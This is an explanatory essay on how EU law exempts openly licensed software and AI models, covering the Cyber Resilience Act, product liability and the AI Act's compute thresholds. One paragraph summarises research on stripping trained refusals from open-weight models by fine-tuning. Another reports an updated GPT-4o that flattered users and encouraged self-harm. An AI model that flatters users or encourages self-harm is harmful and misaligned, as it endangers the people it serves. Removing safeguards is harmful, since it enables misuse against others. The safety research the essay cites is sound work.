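# Licence-based exemptions and the release of AI model weights

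## What is a licence-based exemption, and why would a law contain one?

A licence-based exemption is a rule that removes legal duties from a product because of the licence its developer releases it under. The European Union has written such rules into two recent laws: the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models they run on. Under the AI Act, a company that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce some of the documentation required for a closed model. Lawmakers took the idea from software, where programmers have shared code under open licences for decades.

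### Model weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants, so the weights hold what the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer combines them with the text of the question in a long series of multiplications and additions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of researchers, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are files that anyone can copy.

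Anyone who has a model's weight files can run the model on their own or rented machines without asking the developer or sending it any data. They can also study the model's internal computations. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) to handle a minority language better or draft legal documents, and they can pass the result on. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

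*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same access lets people remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. These are harder to remove, but further training can do it, and thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose are in circulation. Casper and colleagues think technical defences can at best make removing safeguards onerous.

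A model's size gives some protection against misuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the misuse risk from the largest models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups, because these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. The protection is limited, because one group can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for everyone else.

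A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it can't undo publication. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people have been downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to switch. Hugging Face could remove the files, which would stop many casual users, but anyone who had kept a copy could go on using and sharing it.

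### Licences and the four freedoms

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute a work. A licence is the author's permission for other people to do some of those things, on stated conditions. The free software movement wanted licences that permit nearly everything. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software as software that users are free to run for any purpose, study and change, redistribute, and distribute in modified form. The usual shorthand is use, study, modify and share.

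The test is stricter than the shorthand suggests. The permission must cover businesses and be permanent, so a licence that the developer can revoke at will does not qualify. "Free" refers to liberty, and selling copies is allowed. A licence may require people who pass the program on to grant the same freedoms, because this protects the next user's freedoms. The GNU Project calls this arrangement copyleft.

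EU lawmakers borrowed much of this. Under Recital 102 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's binding articles, a licence counts as free and open-source when it lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the work. The licence may still require them to credit the original provider and keep comparable terms.

To study or change an ordinary program, people need its source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. AI models have no agreed equivalent. People often change models by fine-tuning the weights, but the original developer also had the training data and training code, and experts dispute whether a model can be "open source" without them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, sorts models by these components. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is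 Better* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of a closed model, which customers can use but cannot download any part of. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b is released with its weights but not its training data. A fully open model also includes the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it.

The Open Source Initiative gives Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as its example of a fully open model. Ai2 had published the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so researchers could add new information to the data and watch the model memorise and forget it, which they couldn't have done with the final weights alone.

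A developer can publish a model's files and still restrict their use through a licence. The BigScience research collaboration released BLOOM with its weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts how people may use it. Such a licence limits what people may lawfully do with the weights, but anyone who has the files is still able to use them in ways it forbids. A developer who cannot see how people use a model will often not learn that someone has broken the terms.

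### Why lawmakers exempt open work

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, which might be a reason for stricter rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as unsettled whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties. The arguments for exemption come largely from software, and some apply to AI better than others.

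The simplest reason is cost. Product rules are written for companies with revenue and compliance staff, and much open software is made without either. While the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, the Open Source Initiative's *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* pointed out that even the Linux Foundation, one of the larger organisations in the field, had no staff to ensure that code complies and would have to hire a new unit without product revenue to pay for it. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, another comment on the draft, said that obliging every open-source developer to hire a compliance department "would be the end of the concept". The recitals of the final law name the people the EU had in mind, including individuals, small firms, not-for-profit organisations and academic researchers.

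This argument fits a doctoral student who fine-tunes a small model and posts the result, but not a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on development. A regulator cannot tell from the licence which of the two released a model, because the four freedoms describe what users may do and set no limit on the developer's wealth.

A related argument is about who should carry the duty. If the author of a free component is exempt, the company that builds it into a paid product can still be answerable for the whole product. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* favours this arrangement because it puts the cost on those who are making money. The AI Act takes the same approach to open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Recital 89*, their makers have no duties to the companies that use them, and lawmakers only encourage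 them to document their work. The argument is weaker for a large model, because the company that builds on it needs to know how the developer trained and tested it, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

Lawmakers also reason that published work needs less compulsory disclosure because people can examine it themselves. *Recital 102* treats an openly licensed model as highly transparent if the public can get its weights and information on its architecture and use. This reasoning has some merit because, as Tse and colleagues note, some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and testers who have them can attack a model with the same tools that a real attacker would use. But having more testers improves the chance of finding a flaw without guaranteeing it, and the weights reveal little about the data used to train them. EU lawmakers acknowledge in *Recital 104* that an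 open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the Act still requires developers of open models to publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy.

There is also an economic case for an exemption, because someone who gets a working model for free can build on it without paying to train one. *Recital 102* accordingly refers to research, innovation and growth. The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions models that developers adapt to medical note-taking or to languages that large companies neglect. It also puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so open release spreads near-frontier abilities, including dangerous ones.

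Open release distributes a model's files more evenly than its benefits. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that a system can carry an open-source licence and still be out of reach for most people, because the data, computing power and expertise needed to operate it are concentrated elsewhere. An exemption from paperwork does not change that concentration.

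### What an exemption can depend on

A lawmaker who accepts some of these arguments still has to decide what qualifies a work for the exemption. One option is its licence. An official can read the licence, and a permissive one secures the economic benefit fairly directly because it guarantees that others may build on the work.

Another condition is the absence of commercial activity, which follows from the argument about cost. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to open-source software that its maker does not monetise. Charging for the software counts as commercial, as does charging more for technical support than it costs to provide. During the drafting, the Open Source Initiative objected that open-source projects operate in too many different ways for a single test of commercial activity to suit them all.

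US export law exempts most software and technology from control once it is published. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, this means making it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The author need not grant the four freedoms. Regulators have already made exceptions where they thought the file itself too dangerous. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, and so do files that someone could feed into a machine tool to produce the frame of a gun.

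The remaining candidate is the model's capability. This is hard to measure, so regulators often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a stand-in. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the AI Act places models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a category of systemic risk, where the open-source exemption no longer applies. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a US framework of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the AI Act, it would have left open-weight models exempt at any level of compute, because the controls covered only closed models, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

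Suppose a company of forty people trains a model called Heron with 4 × 10^24 operations, posts the weights on a public website under a licence that grants all four freedoms, and earns nothing from it. Each of the four triggers, used alone, would exempt Heron, but their results diverge when the facts change. The table changes one fact at a time and shows which triggers would still exempt the model.

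| What the company does | Licence | No commercial activity | Publication | Compute below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Heron as described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a licence clause against military use | No, if any limit on use disqualifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sells technical support at a profit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives copies only to approved researchers, who may not share them | No | Yes | No | Yes |
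| Trains a successor with 3 × 10^25 operations and releases it on Heron's original terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The weights in the first four rows are identical and have the same abilities. The company that restricts copies to approved researchers keeps the most control over misuse, but it loses the exemption under two of the four triggers.

Actual laws combine these triggers. In the European Commission's *Article 53* text of the AI Act, the exemption for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, requires both a free and open-source licence and public weights, and it excludes models with systemic risk. Osborne adds that a recital withdraws the exemption from developers who monetise the model.

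### The incentive

An exemption makes one form of release cheaper than the others, whatever condition triggers it. A developer who would have published openly anyway saves money. One who was nearly indifferent about publishing openly may now do so. One who almost meets the condition has a reason to meet it as cheaply as possible, perhaps by deleting a clause from the licence.

The saving goes to any developer that meets the wording of the exemption. Under a pure licence test, a rich company qualifies if it publishes weights on permissive terms, even if it discloses almost nothing about how it trained the model and could easily afford to comply. BigScience, which published BLOOM's data and code as well as its weights, would fail a strict licence test because it restricted how the model could be used. If lawmakers find that they have rewarded the wrong releases, amending the exemption will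 not recall the weights that developers have already published to obtain it.

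## What happened when EU product law exempted open-source software?

The Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which decides who pays when a defective product hurts someone, are EU laws on ordinary products. Both exempt open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code for free has no duties under either law, but a company that builds the code into a product is responsible for it.

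### From the 2022 proposal to the final Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. The proposal exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it treated charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity, even if the charge only covered costs. Under that wording, a foundation that sold support to pay its maintainers risked having the same duties as a company selling routers. According to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*, several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development".

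Negotiators amended the text before Parliament approved it in March 2024, and the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) marks the changes. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), kept commercial activity as the test. It allowed for support sold at cost and set lighter duties for organisations that sustain open-source projects.

The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence grants the usual freedoms. The licence alone is not enough, as Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a stocktaking article on the French free-software site LinuxFr. A contractor who writes a program for one client and delivers it under an open licence, without publishing it, has not openly shared the code. The contractor therefore counts as the manufacturer of a commercial product and gets none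 of the relief for open-source software.

### What counts as commercial

Besides a price and profitable support, the Act's recitals list other signs of commercial activity, such as offering the software as a platform for selling other services, or requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. Donations can count if they exceed the project's costs, but not if the people accepting them don't intend to make a profit.

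Under the recitals, an open-source project also does not become commercial just because manufacturers fund it or contribute code. A non-profit can earn a surplus from its project if it spends the money on its non-profit aims. A component counts as commercially supplied only if its own maker monetises it, however many companies build it into their products. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties, and hosting code on a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially.

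The European Commission published its interpretation of the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance has 67 worked examples and is not binding, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The magazine Open Source For You reports that a project comes under the Act if it has a paid enterprise edition, or if users effectively have to make a "donation" to get the software or its essential updates.

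A developer whose software counts as commercial has a manufacturer's duties. It must assess and document the product's security risks, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. It must also apply the CE marking, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules.

### The steward

Many companies depend on open-source projects that nobody sells, and often a foundation supports such a project. The Act calls this kind of organisation an open-source software steward. A steward gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that it remains viable. Hosting the code or steering its development can count as support.

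Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward's main duty is to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to write secure software, handle vulnerabilities well and report them voluntarily. A steward must also cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. A steward may not apply the CE marking. Authorities cannot fine a steward for any infringement, and under the recitals member states should not impose other financial penalties instead.

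The law was unclear about the many software companies that publish a free edition of a program and sell a fuller one. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that sells a product. The French phrase is "autre que le fabricant" (other than *the* manufacturer), which Fermigier reads as excluding only a company that would be both manufacturer and steward of the same product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. The July guidance is more permissive than either reading, since it lets one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. Fermigier thinks this is good for software companies but objects that it rests on a document the Commission can revise.

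### Liability for defects

Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

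The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity because, according to the recitals, such software never enters the market. If a manufacturer builds the software into a product it sells, the manufacturer, not the original author, is liable for damage caused by a defect in the software.

It would be odd to make the victim seek compensation from the component's author instead of the manufacturer. The manufacturer chose the component, had a chance to test it, and has revenue to pay for insurance. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, but a manufacturer cannot use a contract term to limit its liability to an injured person.

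The exemption leaves a gap when no manufacturer comes between the developer and the user. Someone who downloads a volunteer's program and suffers damage from running it has no claim against the volunteer under the directive. They may still have a claim under national law, for instance if the volunteer was negligent.

The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same day as the deadline for member states to write them into national law. In early December it was unclear how many would be on time. A delay would matter to claimants because they generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. In a country that misses the deadline, they would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

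### One library under both laws

Suppose a developer, Marta, writes Tern, a small open-source library that reads messages on a home network. A manufacturer builds Tern into an internet-connected heater. In 2028, when both laws apply in full, an attacker uses a flaw in Tern to run heaters at maximum power, and one starts a fire that destroys a family's kitchen. Marta's legal position depends on how she supplies Tern. The table compares her arrangement with two others.

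| Who supplies Tern | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, unpaid, on a public repository | No duties | Not liable |
| A non-profit foundation, with regular funding from manufacturers | Steward: security policy, limited reporting, no fines | Not liable, unless it supplies Tern commercially |
| A company that sells Tern with a support contract | Manufacturer: full duties | Liable, alongside the heater manufacturer |

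The heater manufacturer's duties are nearly the same in all three cases. Before using Tern, it had to exercise due diligence, for example by checking whether the library receives regular security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running its own tests. When it learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell whoever maintains Tern about the flaw and share the code for any fix it writes.

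The family can claim from the heater manufacturer, which cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. If Tern came from Marta or the foundation, the manufacturer bears the cost alone. If Tern came from a company, the family can claim from either business. A manufacturer that has paid can then try to recover some of the money from the library company, unless that company was a small enterprise when it put Tern on the market and the manufacturer had waived this right by contract.

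Paid support may have different effects under the two laws. If the company gave Tern away and made a profit only from support, the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals would suggest that it was engaged in commercial activity. The directive's recitals mention a price and personal data but not support contracts, so a court might have to decide whether the company was liable.

### How manufacturers and maintainers are coping

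The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and it covers products that were already on the market. Most other duties under the Act, including the steward's, start on 11 December 2027, so the evidence so far is mainly about preparation.

Awareness of the Act was low in the summer. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and not ready for it. Many of them may have no duties under the Act, but a maintainer who doesn't know about the commercial-activity test won't know that a new support contract could make them a manufacturer.

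When reporting began, according to Fermigier, companies had to type their reports by hand into about twenty fields on ENISA's platform, which did not accept attachments or submissions from other software. The EU had not yet published any harmonised standards, the technical specifications that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. It had also not set up the Act's voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which would spare manufacturers from each having to vet the same library.

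Manufacturers are finding due diligence difficult. At a workshop in Prague, manufacturers and maintainers asked what a company should do about a component with only one maintainer, and how small manufacturers could get useful security information without building their own tools (OpenSSF, 2026). They had no easy answer for abandoned projects or maintainers who don't reply. Some manufacturers also keep their security fixes private because they fear revealing which components they use. The Act will require them to share such fixes from December 2027, and they will have to do so if the transfer of responsibility is to improve the shared code as well as the products. The workshop's participants were already engaged with the Act, so less prepared companies may be doing worse.

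The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, released a free, EU-funded toolkit for small and medium-sized companies the day before reporting began. It helps them identify the components in their software, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare the paperwork (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*).

Critics of the 2022 proposal got much of what they wanted. Fermigier judges that the final Act and the guidance spare individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises. The argument for exempting them is that the compliance work then falls on companies with customers and revenue, while manufacturers remain free to fund the projects they depend on. But the exemption does not require manufacturers to fund them, and Fermigier lists who pays the maintainers as an unresolved question.

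Duties also begin abruptly for individuals. According to *Open source projects* (2025), a draft FAQ by the Eclipse Foundation's ORC working group, the Act does not cover a person who does not monetise their project, or who monetises it without intending to make a profit. Only a legal person can be a steward and have a steward's lighter duties, so a lone developer who starts to earn a modest profit from support goes straight from no duties to a manufacturer's duties. They can avoid this by charging no more than their costs, which is a strange incentive when so many projects are short of money for security work.

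### Would downloadable weights qualify?

Heron, the freely licensed and unmonetised model from the earlier example, is exempt from both laws if its weights are open-source software, but it is unsettled whether weights are software.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the computer code in an electronic system. In *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the law firm BCLP reads this definition broadly, to include all code that lets someone give a computer orders. A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) describes computer code as either machine code or source code, both of which consist of instructions. A weights file consists of numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies. On a narrow reading of the definition, the file is data, and the Act would not apply to publishing it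 alone, though an app that cannot work without the weights would still be a product. The draft guidance mentions the overlap with the AI Act only as a possible subject for later guidance.

The Product Liability Directive is a little clearer, because its recitals name AI systems as software and treat their providers as manufacturers. But the recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A court could regard published weights either as the core of an AI system or as information, since they do nothing until someone runs them.

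Even if weights are software, they must be open-source software to be exempt. Both laws refer to openly shared source code, and experts disagree about what that means for a model. Heron qualifies if sharing the weights is enough, but most open-weight models don't qualify if the training data and training code must be shared too. A model that doesn't qualify could be covered even if it is free, because both laws can apply to products that a business supplies free of charge, and only free and open-source software benefits from the rule that unmonetised supply is not commercial. A licence clause against military use could also disqualify a model.

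A company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service is harder to classify. The Cyber Resilience Act treats an intention to monetise as a sign of commercial activity, and gives the example of a platform through which a manufacturer sells other services. Free weights might fit that description. The company could reply that the weights resemble the free edition of a program, for which the July guidance would let it be a steward. The AI Act has its own monetisation test for models.

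Even if Heron is clearly exempt, passing responsibility to the integrator works less well for weights than for code. The heater manufacturer can read Tern's code, find the faulty line and repair it. A company that builds Heron into a product can test and fine-tune the model, but it usually can't trace a bad answer to a particular part of the weights, and it learns little about the model's behaviour from finding no vulnerabilities listed in a database. The company would still be liable for a defect in the model unless it could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

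And many people who download weights never sell a product. Someone who removes Heron's safeguards and uses the model at home to defraud pensioners is not an integrator who must carry out due diligence, and there is no manufacturer between Heron's developer and the victims. The directive would not help these victims anyway, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

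## Which duties does the EU AI Act waive for openly licensed models?

The AI Act has two exemptions for open releases. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose AI models, which developers build into such applications. A single release can involve both. If the company behind Heron also publishes a free chat program that runs on it, Article 2(12) determines the company's duties for the program, and the other two articles determine its duties for the model.

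### Openly licensed systems

Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to an AI system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk (used in hiring or lending, for instance), prohibited by Article 5, or subject to the transparency duties of Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

These exceptions remove most of the exemption's effect, because the Act imposes very few duties on any other system. A spam filter, for example, is subject to almost no duties whatever its licence. The main duty that an open licence lifts is Article 4, on helping staff to understand AI, and lawmakers weakened that duty in 2026.

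They did so in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. It added two bans to Article 5, on systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

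These bans apply to openly licensed systems too. They cover systems made to produce such material, as well as general image generators that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must respond, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals give open-source releases as an example, so lawmakers fitted this duty to what an open developer can do rather than waiving it.

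Another rule on high-risk systems is harder to apply to downloadable models. Article 25(4) requires a company that makes a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs. People who publish components under an open licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would require the developer of an openly licensed general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk system, including companies the developer has never heard of.

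### The three duties lifted from models

Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A developer that uploads weights to a public repository is therefore the provider, not the site that hosts the files. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of providers' obligations. The Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

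Articles 53(2) and 54(6) lift three duties from providers of openly licensed models:

- Keeping technical documentation. This is a record of how the provider trained and tested the model, with the results of its evaluations. The provider has to keep it up to date and hand it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request.
- Informing downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They need to know what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it.
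- Appointing an authorised representative in the EU. This applies only to providers based elsewhere, who must otherwise do it before they release the model.

Besides meeting the conditions on licence, monetisation and public weights, the provider must publish information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects the information on use to cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. Much of this overlaps with what downstream providers would have received without the exemption. The exemption spares the provider more work by waiving the technical documentation, which according to the Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines also covers the data, computing resources and energy used.

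Two duties still apply to every provider, including those that release openly licensed models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders opt out of data mining of their works, and they must publish a summary of the content used for training.

The European Commission justifies this split with the reasoning in recitals 102 to 104 that an open release makes the model fairly transparent but does not necessarily reveal its training data or show whether the developer complied with copyright law.

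The same reasoning would support keeping part of the technical documentation requirement. People who download Heron can test it themselves, but they cannot tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or what the results were. Even if those results were alarming, the developer has no duty under Article 53 to record them. The AI Office can still request information from an exempt provider, and it can download the open weights without asking and evaluate the model itself, but it may have no test records to start from.

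### Where the rules for models begin

These duties apply only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters (individual weights) on a large amount of data typically takes that many operations. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23.

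The Commission proposed a different threshold during its consultation. It had based that figure partly on several small models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and it changed the figure after deciding that these models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

The AI Act's duties for model developers apply only to models placed on the market, which means supplied in the course of a commercial activity, the same phrase that limits the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act says that such supply can be free of charge, so a company is not exempt merely because it gives away weights. A university that posts a research model with no commercial purpose may have no duties under the AI Act, whatever licence it chooses.

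Most people who modify someone else's model are also exempt from the duties of a provider. The European Commission treats them as new providers only if they significantly change the model. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Heron would be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. Modifiers who do reach it have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data, unless the original model had systemic risk.

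A doctoral student who fine-tunes a small model and posts the result does not need the exemption. It mainly helps organisations that can afford to train a large model from scratch.

### The systemic-risk line

A general-purpose model has systemic risk, and so loses the exemption, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

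A developer can estimate this figure from its hardware or from the model itself. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the number of operations a chip can do per second at its peak, and U the share of that peak it achieves on average. For many language models, there is a simpler approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

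Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 9.5 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (9.5 × 10^12), or about 4 × 10^24. On 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, the training would take about 47 days. With 24 trillion tokens, the total would have passed 10^25 and Heron would have lost its exemption.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which puts it below the threshold for general-purpose models. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer used eleven times as much data.

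For the 10^23 test, developers count only the operations that directly contributed to adjusting the weights, whereas the 10^25 test includes nearly all operations that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the operations spent on all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute behind each. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

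The official compute figure can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another, usually larger one. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a closed model, distil it into a smaller one with 5 × 10^24, and release the smaller one openly under the exemption. The company would have to count the compute used to generate any private training data with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model itself. The open model could then be considerably more capable than its official compute suggests.

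The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the computing they will use before the main training run. Early notice is especially useful for an open model because the Commission learns about the model before anyone can download it.

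The provider can argue that its model should not count as having systemic risk. For example, the developer of Heron's successor, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, could submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the best. This becomes easier to show as the best models improve, because the European Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. The developer could not rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that there is none. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees, the model loses its systemic-risk status and could qualify for the open-source exemption again.

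The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII such as benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can use this power to designate a very capable distilled model. But under one of the criteria, a model is presumed to have a large impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which suits a hosted service better than files that people download without registering.

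Designation can also come too late to control the spread of the weights. The provider's new duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then people may have been downloading the model for months. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months.

### What four providers owe

The table compares four providers of general-purpose AI models. The openly licensed models meet all the conditions for the exemption, and the Commission has not designated either of the models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk.

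| Duty | Open, below 10^25 | Closed, below 10^25 | Open, above 10^25 | Closed, above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
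| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, an open licence exempts the provider from preparing two sets of documents, one for regulators and one for companies that build the model into their products. It also exempts providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. It doesn't waive any safety assessment, because closed providers below that threshold don't have to assess systemic risks either. Above the threshold, open providers have the same duties as closed ones.

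The line therefore matters more to open developers than to closed ones. Any provider that crosses 10^25 operations takes on the duties in the last two rows of the table, but an open provider also loses its three exemptions. A company deciding whether to train an open model with 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations thus has an extra reason to stay below the line.

### How the exemption got into the Act

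The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no exemption for open-source AI and no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added an exemption in its negotiating position of 14 June 2023. It covered AI components under open licences unless someone supplied them as part of a prohibited system, a high-risk system or a system with transparency duties. Article 2(12) of the Act clearly derives from this exemption.

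Parliament wanted no exemption for the largest models. Its text gave developers of what it called foundation models, a category close to today's general-purpose models, the same duties whether or not they released the models openly. Meanwhile, the governments of France, Germany and Italy were arguing against any binding rules for such models. The final negotiations ended in December 2023 with a compromise in which providers of general-purpose models have duties, providers of openly licensed ones have fewer, and this reduction does not apply to models with systemic risk. Parliament was responsible for putting open source into the Act, but its own text treated open models more strictly than the Act does.

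The Omnibus did not change this compromise. It amended other parts of Article 2 but left paragraph 12 and Articles 53 and 54 unchanged. The postponement of the high-risk duties does not extend to general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, explains that the Omnibus did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models.

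### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so it does not qualify for the extra time. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them if they cannot undo past actions, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

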